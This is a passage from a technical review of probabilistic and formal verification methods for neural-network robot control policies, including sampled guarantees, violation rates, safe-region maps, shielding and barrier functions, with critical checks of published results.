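The covered fraction also does not measure how bad the outputs outside it are. In this example the worst output is only 0.5 below the claimed limit, but another network's could be much further below. Marzari and colleagues derive a bound on this error from the Lipschitz constant, since a sample close to the worst input must have an output close to the worst output. They acknowledge that the bound can be too loose to be useful when there are many inputs. For a lidar with 30 beams, each wrong by up to 2 centimetres, a ball of radius 2 centimetres takes up about two parts in a hundred trillion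 of the box, so it would take about 50 trillion samples on average to hit such a ball once.

### An hour of decisions

A robot that makes ten decisions a second needs 36,000 checks an hour. At 99.9 per cent confidence per check, as many as 36 of the guarantees could be false on average. To be 99.9 per cent confident that all 36,000 guarantees hold, a designer can divide the permitted 0.1 per cent chance of error equally among the checks. Each check is then allowed a chance of error of about 2.8 in 100 million, which requires only about 3,470 samples per check.

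The extra samples increase confidence in the same coverage as before, so each check may still leave 0.5 per cent of its box uncovered. If the true distances are spread uniformly within each box, up to 180 of the 36,000 could fall in the uncovered parts, even though every guarantee is true. Reducing the 180 to one would take about 626,000 samples per check.

The figure of 180 is an upper limit, and the average is much lower. A box with violation rate p passes the check with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it passes and the true input is also a violation is p(1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most about 1/(2.718n) for any p, because the samples are more likely to detect a higher violation rate. With 3,470 samples, there would be fewer than four such cases an hour on average, and not all of them would end in a collision.

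### Inputs that are not spread evenly

These figures hold only if the true inputs are spread over the box in the same way as the samples. Suppose a biased sensor always reports the small network's first input as 2, its upper limit, while the second input still varies uniformly. The input then always lies on the edge of the box that contains the triangle's longest side, and the chance of a violation rises from 0.011 per cent to about 3 per cent.

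With many inputs, even harmless sensor errors can concentrate where random samples rarely fall. For the 30-beam lidar, readings with all 30 errors below 1.67 centimetres make up less than 0.5 per cent of the box, because a uniform draw nearly always puts at least one error close to the limit. A policy could choose a forbidden action at all of these readings, and a guarantee of 99.5 per cent coverage would still hold. Real errors often cluster near zero, so in practice almost all readings might fall in this part of the box.

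Random sampling guarantees even less against an adversary who can choose the input, because they will look for the worst one. In the small network, gradient descent could lead an attacker to the triangle despite its tiny area. Ruling out such an attack requires a proof that covers the whole box.

For random errors, the monitor can draw its samples from the sensor's actual error distribution. Wilks's argument requires only that the samples are independent and come from the distribution of interest, so they need not be uniform. R then becomes a probability, which is what an operator usually wants to know. However, the error distribution is hard to know, because a few hundred calibration readings contain little information about rare errors.

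If the errors follow a known Gaussian distribution, a verifier can bound the probability of a safe output with certainty. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples only to decide where to cut the input space. It then uses CROWN to try to prove that each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the pieces proved safe is a lower bound, and one minus the total for those proved unsafe is an upper bound. The method keeps cutting the most probable undecided piece until the two bounds are close enough. An unlucky sample can therefore slow the method down but can't make its bounds wrong.

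### The violation rate as a description of risk

Sampling is better suited to measuring how widespread violations are than to showing that there are none. The violation rate, the measure of this, goes back to *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021), which aimed to check broad rules such as "if there is an obstacle close to the left, never turn left". Trained policies almost always break such a rule somewhere, so a yes-or-no verifier gives the same answer for a good policy and a bad one.

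The tool ProVe uses branch and bound with interval propagation instead of sampling. It stops splitting a box of inputs once it has shown that the network either never or always chooses the forbidden action there. It splits the undecided boxes down to a set resolution, such as the precision of the sensor, and divides the volume in violation by the total volume. On 15 standard properties of the aircraft system ACAS Xu, ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total, compared with 25,527 seconds for an earlier verifier, Neurify.

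Corsi and colleagues compared violation rates with estimated collisions for six aircraft policies that all earned the maximum reward. They used two properties, "never turn left if an intruder is close on the left" and its mirror image. They estimated collisions by comparing each policy's choices with the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous situations.

| Violation rate | Estimated collisions |
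|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

The violation rate ranks the six policies correctly, which their rewards could not do. It is less useful as a probability, since it ranges from about three to seven times the collision figure. It also isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on the probability of failure, although Corsi and colleagues call it one. In their example, CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, the violations lay in states that the agent rarely visited in 10,000 episodes. But a robot that spends its day in narrow corridors could constantly meet a small violating region, and its failure rate would then exceed the violation rate.

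Their training curves for a wheeled robot and a robot arm also show why a designer might track both success rate and violation rate. Late in training, policies with the same success rate had very different violation rates, and safety declined overall as the agents learned shorter, riskier paths.

A controller can also use ProVe's list of violating boxes at run time by searching it for the current input. Each movement of the robot arm took about 0.01 seconds, and a full search finished within that time. At a violation rate of about 12 per cent, the list was so long that a search would have taken about 1.02 seconds.

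### Counting violations with a random method

ProVe becomes slow as the number of inputs grows. Marzari and colleagues propose a randomised method, CountingProVe, that gives bounds on the violation rate. It first tries to count the violations exactly, but stops after a fraction of a second. It then samples some violations, cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side, keeps one side at random and tries again.

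After s cuts, the surviving piece contains on average 1/2ˢ of all the violations, so multiplying its count by 2ˢ gives an estimate that is right on average. CountingProVe divides this estimate by 2^β to make it cautious. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that can't be negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so the lowered estimate is too high with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe repeats the procedure t times and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if all t results are. The chance of that is at most 2^(−βt), even when poor cuts make the bound looser.

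The experiments use β = 0.02 and t = 350, which gives a lower bound with 99.2 per cent confidence. Counting the safe inputs in the same way and subtracting their share from one gives an upper bound. The paper states at least 99 per cent confidence in both bounds together, but either bound can fail, so the argument supports only 98.4 per cent.

On five ACAS Xu networks, CountingProVe's intervals were 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide. One interval was from 2.35 to 5.22 per cent. Each took about four hours to compute, while the exact method had not finished after 24 hours, so CountingProVe is a tool for use before deployment.

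Plain sampling would have worked almost as well on these networks. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, shows that 6,623 random inputs are enough to estimate the violation rate to within 2 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. Networks this small can process that many inputs in well under a second. CountingProVe has a clearer advantage when violations are too rare to appear in random samples, because its exact counter can still detect them, but the published ACAS Xu rates are not that low.

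### The violation value: online, but during training

A fast estimate is also useful in reinforcement learning. When a robot collides in training, the usual penalty marks one action in one state as bad and gives little information about nearly identical states. *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises the agent with a *violation value*, a sampled violation rate for a region around a state that led to an unsafe outcome. The method combines ideas from two 2023 papers. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* estimates the share of unsafe decisions around the current state, and *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* collects the safety properties during training.

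The doctoral thesis *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (Marzari, 2026) describes the method and its experiments in detail. When an action causes a collision, the training program draws a small box next to the state just before the collision and forbids that action in the box. It merges similar boxes. When the agent gets into a dangerous state that lies in one or more of these boxes, the program samples states from each box and calculates the share in which the current policy would choose the forbidden action. It uses this share to reduce the agent's reward.

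The thesis gives a sample size of (3/τ²) ln(2/δ) for an error of at most τ with confidence 1 − δ. Keeping the error within 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence therefore takes about 6,360 samples, although 1,060 are enough by Hoeffding's inequality. In a test on three navigation properties and ten policies, 10,000 samples gave an average violation value of 76.17 per cent, while ProVe computed 76.53 per cent. Sampling took 0.06 seconds, and ProVe took 157 seconds.

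The main experiments used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with 22 lidar beams. All the methods build on PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. One version adds the violation value, and another adds a fixed penalty for each collision. LPPO, RCPO and P3O use more elaborate ways to limit collisions. The table shows average results in an environment not used in training.

| Method | Goals reached | Collisions | Violation value |
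|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with violation value | 8.8 | 1.8 | 1.3% |
| PPO with fixed penalty | 8.4 | 2.4 | 2.1% |
| P3O | 6.3 | 2.3 | 1.9% |
| RCPO | 4.9 | 2.1 | 2.0% |
| LPPO | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.8% |

The violation value led to the best average in every column, but the difference in collisions is small compared with the variation between runs (the standard deviation was 0.9 for the new method and 1.6 for LPPO). The clearest gain over the three more elaborate methods is in goals reached.

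Marzari also measured the final policies with a formal verifier on properties an engineer wrote by hand. With fixed obstacles, the average violation rate was 1.01 per cent for the new method and between 1.08 and 2.93 per cent for the others. With moving obstacles, it was 0.03 per cent for the new method and between 0.08 and 0.16 per cent for the others. However, the new method had a higher violation rate than LPPO for turning right towards a nearby obstacle (1.81 per cent compared with 0.5 per cent), partly because LPPO had learned to stay where it was.

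The thesis also reports differences in violation value as "fewer collisions", such as 1,350 fewer than with the fixed penalty. That number is a difference of 4.5 percentage points multiplied by 30,000 sampled decisions. It refers to sampled inputs at which the policy would choose a forbidden action, not to actual collisions.

"Online" here means that the program collects properties and estimates violations while the agent is still learning. The estimates are used to change the policy's weights, not to judge a deployed robot's next action, and they don't guarantee anything about the finished policy. An estimate takes 0.06 seconds, so a runtime monitor could compute one within a control interval of 0.1 seconds, but these experiments did not test such a monitor. The estimate would also be too coarse to show that an action is safe. With 10,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error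 at 1.6 percentage points, so the true violation rate could be over 1 per cent even if the estimate were zero.

### Sampled ranges inside linear relaxation

Sampling can also speed up a proof by replacing only part of it. Linear relaxation bounds each ReLU with straight lines, which fit badly if the assumed range of the unit's input is too wide. PT-LiRPA, the verifier by Marzari and colleagues, estimates these ranges by running the network on random inputs from the box and recording the smallest and largest value at every hidden unit. It then passes the ranges to CROWN or a similar method.

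In the small network, interval propagation gives an upper bound of 28 for the hidden value z₃, whose true maximum is 22. PT-LiRPA estimates this maximum at about 21.9 from 10,000 samples. Using that estimate raises CROWN's lower bound on the output from −42 to −34.4, close to the true minimum of −33.

The combined method is more cautious than sampling the output directly. Plain sampling would usually accept the false claim that the output stays above −32.5, because sampled outputs never go beyond the true range. PT-LiRPA's bound of −34.4 is too low to support the claim, so the monitor would return "unknown". The straight lines loosen the bound, which often makes up for sampled ranges that are slightly too narrow, but not always, so the final bound can still be wrong.

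One can obtain a guarantee by applying Wilks's result to every hidden unit, but this takes many samples in large networks. The units' errors add up, so each unit may leave only a tiny fraction uncovered. For a network with 2,048 hidden units, 99.9 per cent coverage and 99 per cent confidence, the formula by Marzari and colleagues requires about 25 million samples per unit. With the 350,000 samples they use in most of their experiments, the covered fraction would fall to about 93 per cent.

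They therefore add a second guarantee, meant to hold for the entire box, from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest and smallest values. The idea is to judge from the lowest samples how much further down the true minimum might be. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the smallest and second-smallest sampled values, the method lowers the estimate Y₁ by

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−1/a) − 1)

Here p is the permitted chance of error, and a describes how quickly inputs become rare as their values approach the minimum. The share of the box with values within t of the minimum grows like tᵃ. The method estimates a from the lowest samples and treats the maximum the same way. In the small network, the correction raises the upper limit for z₃ to about 22.3, so the range now includes the true maximum, and the final bound becomes −34.9.

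The paper prints the exponent as −a, but the growth law leads to −1/a. The output of the small network, for example, has a = 2 near its minimum. For p = 0.01, the correct formula then lowers the estimate by about 198 times the gap between the two smallest samples, while the printed one lowers it by about 49 times that gap. If the experiments used the printed formula, their corrections were too small wherever a was greater than 1.

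The guarantee also assumes that the samples are independent and uniform, that there are enough of them for the growth law to apply near the extreme, and that the estimate of a is accurate. The theory suits smooth networks. For ReLU networks, Marzari and colleagues propose fixing which units are on or off and keeping only the samples that match. Marzari adds in the thesis that, unlike Wilks's result, this approach gives no formula for the number of samples needed for a desired precision. An estimate can fall short even with the correction. Applied directly to the small network's output, the correction gave a maximum of 18.83, below the true 18.89.

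Confidence for a whole network is even harder to obtain. Each of m hidden units has two limits that can fail, so the overall confidence is at least 1 − 2mp. With 2,048 units, reaching 99 per cent requires p to be about 2.4 in a million. The paper reports corrections averaging 8 to 10 per cent of the estimated limits, but these are for p = 0.01, which is too large for the formula to give any guarantee for the whole network. Corrections grow in inverse proportion to p, so the stricter value would make them about 4,000 times as large and eliminate any gain over ordinary bounds.

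The experiments are therefore better evidence that sampled ranges work in practice than that the results hold with the stated 99 per cent confidence. On one MNIST image, PT-LiRPA's bounds enclosed the exact range of all ten outputs and were tighter than those of CROWN with optimised slopes. In a larger comparison, Marzari and colleagues measured the certified radius, the largest input error for which a method certifies the network's answer. The figures are averages over ten images per network. CIFAR is a collection of small colour photographs.

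| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomised smoothing | CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

PROVEN and randomised smoothing are earlier probabilistic methods. PROVEN combines linear relaxation with limits on how far random inputs are likely to change the output. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input and certifies the resulting smoothed classifier rather than the original network. PT-LiRPA's radius was up to 3.31 times PROVEN's and up to 2.26 times that of randomised smoothing, but the gain over PROVEN was negligible on the first network, and randomised smoothing had the larger radius on the last. The PROVEN figures come from its original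 paper because the code was not available.

The sampled ranges helped α,β-CROWN reach more verdicts on hard problems from the verification competition. In one image benchmark, it certified 21 of 24 properties as safe, up from 15, and left none "unknown". The total time fell from 1,430 to 426 seconds. The sampled ranges saved no time on another benchmark, where the ordinary bounds were already good enough.

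A runtime monitor has to sample quickly. The paper reports that 350,000 samples took between 1 and 4 milliseconds on a server graphics card. For the five-layer CIFAR network, that would require over six trillion multiplications in 4 milliseconds, far more than the card can perform, so the timer probably stopped before the card had finished. The total times are a better guide. One ACAS Xu property took 16.4 seconds for 45 networks, or about 0.36 seconds each, which is too slow for a robot that decides ten times a second.

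## Can unsafe regions be mapped before deployment and looked up during it?

Bound propagation and random sampling both take time at every decision, even if the robot has seen nearly the same readings before. An engineer can instead do the heavy computation once, before deployment. A program splits the policy's input space into boxes and labels each one as certified or uncertified. During operation, the monitor only has to find the box that contains the current input. If that box is certified, the robot carries out the policy's action. If not, the monitor runs a slower check or calls the fallback controller.

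Testing one box takes at most two comparisons per input, so searching a short list takes almost no time. But a useful map has to be compact as well as accurate, because searching a long list can take longer than the control interval, as it would have with one of ProVe's lists for the robot arm.

An incomplete map is safer if it lists certified regions rather than unsafe ones. If a map lists 90 per cent of the unsafe volume, a monitor that treats every input outside the list as safe will miss the other 10 per cent. With a map of certified regions, the monitor can treat everything else as uncertified, so gaps in the map only cause unnecessary braking. Either kind of map holds for one fixed set of weights, so retraining the policy means building a new map.

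### Building a map with ε-ProVe

ε-ProVe, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, builds such a map by random sampling. The property again depends on the sign of one number, and here a value of zero or more means that it holds. The program then works through a list of boxes that starts with the whole input set:

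1. Take a box from the list and run the policy on n random inputs from it.
2. If the property holds for every sample, label the box safe. If every sample violates it, label the box unsafe.
3. If the samples are mixed, cut the box in two and put both parts on the list.
4. Stop cutting once a box has sides of length ε. A box that is still mixed at this size stays out of the safe set.

The choice of cut greatly affects the length of the list. The best rule Marzari and colleagues found is to look for the cut that most cleanly separates the safe samples from the violations. On one ACAS Xu network, this rule produced 2,462 safe boxes, while cutting along randomly chosen dimensions produced over 22,000.

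The accompanying theorem assumes that each of the d inputs runs from 0 to 1. With confidence α, it gives two guarantees:

- **Safety:** in every box labelled safe, violations take up at most a share 1 − R of the volume.
- **Coverage:** the safe boxes together cover at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of the true safe region, provided that this region can be cut into boxes whose sides are all at least kε long.

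The safety guarantee is Wilks's result applied to many boxes at once, which takes more samples per box. For R = 0.995, α = 0.999 and up to 10,000 boxes, the formula gives 3,216 samples, and the experiments used 3,500.

### Where the coverage guarantee applies

The coverage guarantee also requires R > 1 − εᵈ. If the policy violates the property everywhere in a large box except a small safe pocket, all the samples may miss the pocket, and ε-ProVe then labels the whole box unsafe. Wilks's result limits the size of a missed pocket to a share 1 − R of the box. The condition ensures that even the smallest box, with volume εᵈ, is larger than that.

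For R = 0.995, the smallest box must therefore fill more than half a per cent of the whole input space. This is a mild demand with two inputs and an absurd one with many:

| Inputs | ε must be above | Shortest side the safe region may have (3ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| 22 | 0.79 | 2.36 |

The last column follows from the coverage formula, which gives zero unless k is at least 3. With five inputs, the required side is already longer than the input range, so the guaranteed coverage is zero. A larger R does not make the guarantee useful. For 22 inputs and ε = 1/3, each box would need about half a trillion samples, and the guaranteed coverage would be one part in 31 billion.

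The published experiments allowed up to 18 cuts in a row. If each cut halves the box, each of the smallest boxes fills 1/262,144 of the input space, but the condition requires at least 1/200. The coverage guarantee therefore does not apply to these maps, even the ones with two inputs. The measured coverage was still good. On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe labelled 78.5 per cent of the input space safe, compared with 79.1 per cent in an exact count. On a navigation policy with 22 inputs, it labelled 53.0 per cent safe, and the true figure, estimated from a million random samples, was 55.9 per cent. This kind of shortfall causes extra calls to the fallback controller, not missed violations.

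The safety guarantee holds without the condition on ε. Marzari and colleagues tested the guarantee by running ProVe on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled "safe" for one small network. Two contained violations, at rates of 0.03 and 0.05 per cent, well below the permitted 0.5 per cent. The guarantee held, but the violations confirm that the "safe" label is not sound.

### A small noise box inside a large certified box

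The permitted 0.5 per cent is a bigger problem for a lookup than for a check of the current decision. Suppose a certified box spans one metre in each of two lidar distances. If each distance can be off by 2 centimetres in either direction, the true distances lie in a noise box 4 centimetres wide on each side. This fills 0.16 per cent of the certified box, so every point in it could be a violation without breaking the guarantee. A monitor that sampled the noise box at run time would detect the violations immediately, but the map would return "safe" each time the robot came back to the same spot.

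Sensor noise also means the monitor has to check the whole noise box rather than just the measured point, because the point may lie in a certified box while part of the noise box extends into an uncertified one. This check is still fast, because two boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap in every dimension.

### Regions that come with a proof

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) certifies regions by linear relaxation, so they contain no violations. The name comes from *preimage*, the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs.

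For the small network, CROWN's lower bound on the output was −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875. This bound falls below −40 in part of the box, so the ordinary check returned "unknown". PREMAP uses the same kind of bound but keeps the part of the box where it proves that the output stays above −40. Here that is the region where 2x₁ + x₂ is below about 4.71, which is all of the box except a triangle at the corner (2, 3). One pass therefore certifies about 92 per cent of the box.

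To certify more, PREMAP splits the box into pieces, as branch and bound does, and repeats the calculation in each. It uses random samples to estimate which piece has the most safe volume still uncertified, and splits that piece next. It also chooses the slopes of the relaxation to enlarge the certified region, whereas a verifier chooses them to raise the worst-case bound. Unrepresentative samples can slow PREMAP down or distort its coverage estimate, but they can't make it certify a region that contains a violation.

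A linear upper bound gives a second map, an over-approximation of the safe region, so every input outside it violates the property. With both maps, a lookup can return all three verdicts: safe inside the under-approximation, unsafe outside the over-approximation, and unknown in between.

PREMAP2 is at least ten times as fast as its predecessor on control tasks, according to *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025). It can also weight inputs by how likely they are when calculating coverage.

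### Fewer boxes with RF-ProVe

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) returns to sampling with RF-ProVe, a method meant to produce a shorter list. ε-ProVe builds a single tree of cuts, and an unlucky early cut can split a large safe region into many fragments. RF-ProVe builds many shallow trees, each at most five cuts deep. It runs the policy on 20,000 random inputs and trains each tree on a different random selection of the results to separate the inputs that satisfy the property from the rest. It then collects the boxes in which all the training inputs satisfy the property, draws 1,379 new samples from each, and discards a box if any sample fails.

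The table shows the number of regions and the share of the target set they cover. LunarLander simulates landing a spacecraft, and Dubins Rejoin simulates an aircraft joining another in formation.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 66 (75.5%) | 72 (76.5%) | 22 (76.8%) |
| LunarLander | 97 (75.1%) | 440 (76.5%) | 42 (75.6%) |
| Dubins Rejoin | 1,002 (78.7%) | 4,929 (85.0%) | 136 (90.1%) |

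PREMAP's regions contain no wrong inputs, while those from the two sampling methods contain 0.3 to 0.5 per cent by volume. Without the new samples, RF-ProVe's error on Dubins Rejoin was 3.4 per cent, and it kept 308 boxes instead of 136.

RF-ProVe's guarantees are weaker than they look. It accepts a box without new samples if at least 1,379 training inputs already lie in it. But the tree fitted the box to those inputs, and Wilks's result requires samples that had no influence on the box. The 99.9 per cent confidence also applies to each box separately, so with 136 boxes, the chance that at least one has more than 0.5 per cent violations could be about 13 per cent. Taking about 2,360 samples per box would reduce that chance to 0.1 per cent, if RF-ProVe tested only those 136 boxes.

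RF-ProVe's coverage theorem, like ε-ProVe's, becomes harder to apply as the number of input dimensions grows. It requires enough training inputs for every box of the smallest size to contain at least 1,379 on average. With 20,000 inputs, such a box must fill about 7 per cent of the space, so for CartPole's four inputs each side must span about 0.51 of the input's range. The theorem also requires the target set to consist of boxes with sides at least three times as long, which would not fit in the input space. The evidence for coverage is therefore the measurement on 10,000 test samples.

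### Switching a shield on and off

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues name shielding as one use for such maps. A *shield* is a program that checks each action against a rule and replaces any action that would break it. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "at every step, no collision", and a synthesis program builds the shield from the rule and a model of how actions change the agent's surroundings. The shield guarantees that the replacement obeys the rule, but not that it is the best action available.

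In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured how much a shield slowed computation in Particle World, a simulated task in which an agent moves to a target in two dimensions while avoiding obstacles. They trained more than 250 agents and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 trials, yet a formal verifier found violations in all of them. A shield that checked every action prevented all collisions in longer tests, but the computation took 31 to 40 times as long as without it. The shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, so most of this time was spent checking actions that didn't need to change.

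Their solution, verification-guided shielding, calls the shield only where the policy might need it:

1. ε-ProVe splits the input space into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that are not.
2. Marabou, the exact solver from the cascade of checkers, examines every probably safe box. If it finds a violation, the box joins the unsafe list.
3. A clustering program merges unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones. In Particle World, there were about 60,000 of them on average.
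4. A logic solver can rewrite the merged list as a shorter formula.
5. During operation, the monitor looks up the current input and calls the shield only if the input is on the unsafe list.

This monitor treats every input outside the unsafe list as safe, which is justified here because Marabou has proved the property for all of those inputs. Merging can add safe inputs to the list, which causes extra shield calls but cannot make the monitor miss a violation.

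For Particle World, the proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy, and splitting took four to eight minutes. Corsi and colleagues also tested Mapless Navigation, in which a robot uses local sensors to find its way through unknown surroundings. The table gives the range over five policies for each task.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the shield ran | 28.6–44.5% | 1.3–61.7% |
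| Relative computing time, shield always on | 31.1–40.0 | 4.4–4.8 |
| Relative computing time, shield guided by map | 13.1–21.5 | 1.5–3.6 |
| Time saved | 40.7–64.8% | 20.5–71.1% |

In Particle World, the map cut shield calls by more than half, but the shield still ran three to eight times as often as an always-on shield changed an action. The extra calls come partly from merging boxes and partly from counting a whole box as unsafe because of one violation.

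The lookup also takes computing time. For the navigation policy that used the shield on 1.3 per cent of steps, the remaining shield calls should have raised the computing time by only about 5 per cent. It rose by 60 per cent, so most of the increase probably came from searching the list. Rewriting the list as a formula made the lookup slightly slower, and the reported results leave out the rewriting step.

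Mapless Navigation had the largest savings but also the weakest guarantee, because Corsi and colleagues skipped Marabou's proofs there to save time and relied on ε-ProVe alone. Outside the listed unsafe regions, its policies therefore ran without a shield on statistical evidence, and up to 0.5 per cent of each trusted box could be unsafe.

The method also needs the property and the shield's rule to match. If the rule concerns one decision at a time, a proof for that decision is enough to leave the shield off. If the rule is longer-term, the shield also has to keep the agent out of dead ends. A step-wise check doesn't detect these, and switching the shield on after the agent has entered one would be too late.

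### From regions to corrections

In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) use enumerated regions to adjust the policy's actions. During training, the program records the states and actions that led to collisions. Engineers then write a property for the neighbourhood of each recorded state, and ε-ProVe enumerates the unsafe regions there. During operation, an optimiser looks for the smallest change to the robot's forward and turning speeds that satisfies a barrier function's condition. If the policy's action already satisfies it, the change is zero.

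The barrier function is

h = ‖p − p_obs‖² − d²

d = max(σ, ‖p − p_area‖²)

Here p is the robot's position, p_obs is the position of a detected obstacle, σ is a fixed minimum distance and p_area is the centre of an enumerated region. The value of h is positive when the robot is further than d from the obstacle. The formula uses only the centres of the enumerated regions, so their shapes do not affect the correction.

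As printed, the formula also wrongly requires more clearance the farther the robot is from the centre of an unsafe region. At 3 metres from the centre, the robot would have to stay 9 metres from the obstacle, while at half a metre, 25 centimetres or σ would be enough. For the wheeled robot, the printed condition also wrongly treats turning as sideways movement. Turning on the spot doesn't change the distance to an obstacle, so the optimiser's calculation could include clearance that the robot has not gained.

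### Does the robot stay in the safe set?

Marzari and colleagues argue that the enumeration yields a valid safe set for a barrier function. They start with a compact set of states around each recorded collision. In this space of sensor readings and positions, a *compact* set is bounded and includes its boundary. They then remove the unsafe boxes, which are closed sets, and state that the remainder is compact.

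This step is false in general, because removing a closed set from a compact set can leave a set that is not compact. For example, [0, 1] is compact, but removing [0.4, 0.6] leaves [0, 0.4) and (0.6, 1], whose union is not compact because it is missing the boundary points 0.4 and 0.6. A simple fix is to enlarge each unsafe box slightly and remove only its interior.

The argument then takes the union of the remaining sets, which can bring unsafe states back. Suppose two neighbourhoods overlap, and the property forbids "forward" in the first and "left" in the second. A state in the overlap where the policy drives forward is excluded from the first remaining set but not from the second, so it is in the union. Excluding it would require subtracting all the unsafe boxes from the union.

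Even a correct proof of compactness would not show that the robot stays in the set. For example, if the safe set is all positions from 0 to 0.4, it is compact, but a cart rolling right at constant speed still leaves it. A proof that the robot stays in the set must show that every state in it leads to a state that is also in it. That depends on how the robot moves, and the enumeration only records what the policy outputs for each input.

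The experiments are therefore the main evidence for this layer. On a real TurtleBot3, the policies collided in 24.9 per cent of runs without the layer and in none with it, and the success rate rose from 72.7 to 100 per cent. These are averages from ten trajectories. With no collisions in ten runs, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true collision rate p is about 26 per cent (from (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05), so the runs do not exclude the original rate of 24.9 per cent. If the robot drove ten trajectories with each of the three policies, or 30 in total, the limit would be about 9.5 per cent.

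With the layer, the simulations also had no collisions in 100 trajectories, which puts the upper limit on the collision rate at about 3 per cent. This is good evidence that the layer works in those environments, but not that the map contributes, because Marzari and colleagues compared the layer only with having no layer. A barrier that kept the robot a fixed distance from detected obstacles might have done equally well without any enumeration.

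### Enumeration as a guide for training

A later paper with Marzari among its authors proves separately that the system stays in the set. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a second network V that defines a safe set as all states x with V(x) ≤ 0. With f(x) for the next state under a fixed backup controller, V must satisfy two conditions:

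if V(x) ≤ 0, then x obeys the safety rule

if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0

An exact solver proves that V meets both conditions for a neural network model of the motion. Enumeration in the style of RF-ProVe only helps to train V. It finds boxes of states in which V breaks a condition, and the training program corrects V with samples from these boxes. The program checks each sample first, so an inaccurate box only wastes time. For a simulated robot arm with six state variables, the certified set contained 69.9 per cent of the truly safe states, compared with 49.0 per cent when gradient descent searched for the violations. For a cart and pole, the certified set was no larger than with gradient descent, because boxes fit the curved boundary poorly.

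The monitor then computes the next state that the proposed action would lead to and evaluates V there, instead of searching a list of boxes. If the result is above zero, it uses the backup controller. In simulations of a small racing car, the shielded controller avoided collisions in all five runs, while the unshielded controller crashed in all five. Five runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 45 per cent.

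With only the backup controller, the car crashed in four of the five runs. The proof rules out crashes if the car starts in the certified set and moves as the verified model predicts, so at least one of these assumptions failed. The simulation included a steering delay and other disturbances. The car also braked whenever its predicted state fell outside the certified set, which may have prevented some crashes, but Clement and colleagues did not include this braking in the proof.

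## How can a monitor predict where the system will go next?

The racing car's certificate is a function that engineers have to train and prove before the car drives. If a monitor has a model of how the robot moves and what its surroundings may do, it can instead compute the next few seconds directly. This *look-ahead check* follows the policy and the model together through several control intervals:

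1. Start with a set that contains every state the robot could be in now, given the sensor errors.
2. Bound the actions that the policy could choose anywhere in this set, for example by linear relaxation.
3. Use the motion model to bound all the states that the robot could pass through before its next decision.
4. If any of these states is unsafe, stop and return "unknown". Otherwise, take the set of states at the end of the interval and go back to step 2.

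The first set contains the robot's true state. If one set contains the true state, the next set contains the true state at the next step, because steps 2 and 3 cover every state in the set. So if no set contains an unsafe state, the robot will stay safe up to the end of the horizon, provided the model is right. An overlap with the unsafe states may be a false alarm, because the sets are over-approximations.

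### Three steps towards a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and its policy sets the speed. With d for the distance to the wall in metres and v for the speed in metres per second, the policy is a network with a single ReLU:

v = ReLU(0.8d − 0.4)

The robot slows down as it approaches and would stop half a metre from the wall. The rule is that it must never get closer than that. It makes a decision every half second and keeps its speed constant in between, so

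next d = d − 0.5v

The sensor reads 1 metre and can be off by up to 5 centimetres, so d lies between 0.95 and 1.05. Over this range the policy outputs speeds from 0.36 to 0.44, which move the robot 18 to 22 centimetres. Interval arithmetic subtracts the longest movement from the closest start to get a lower bound on the next distance, 0.95 − 0.22 = 0.73, and the shortest movement from the farthest start to get an upper bound, 1.05 − 0.18 = 0.87. The table continues the calculation.

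| Time | Distance from intervals | True range of distances |
|---|---|---|
| now | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| 1 second | 0.58 to 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.70 |
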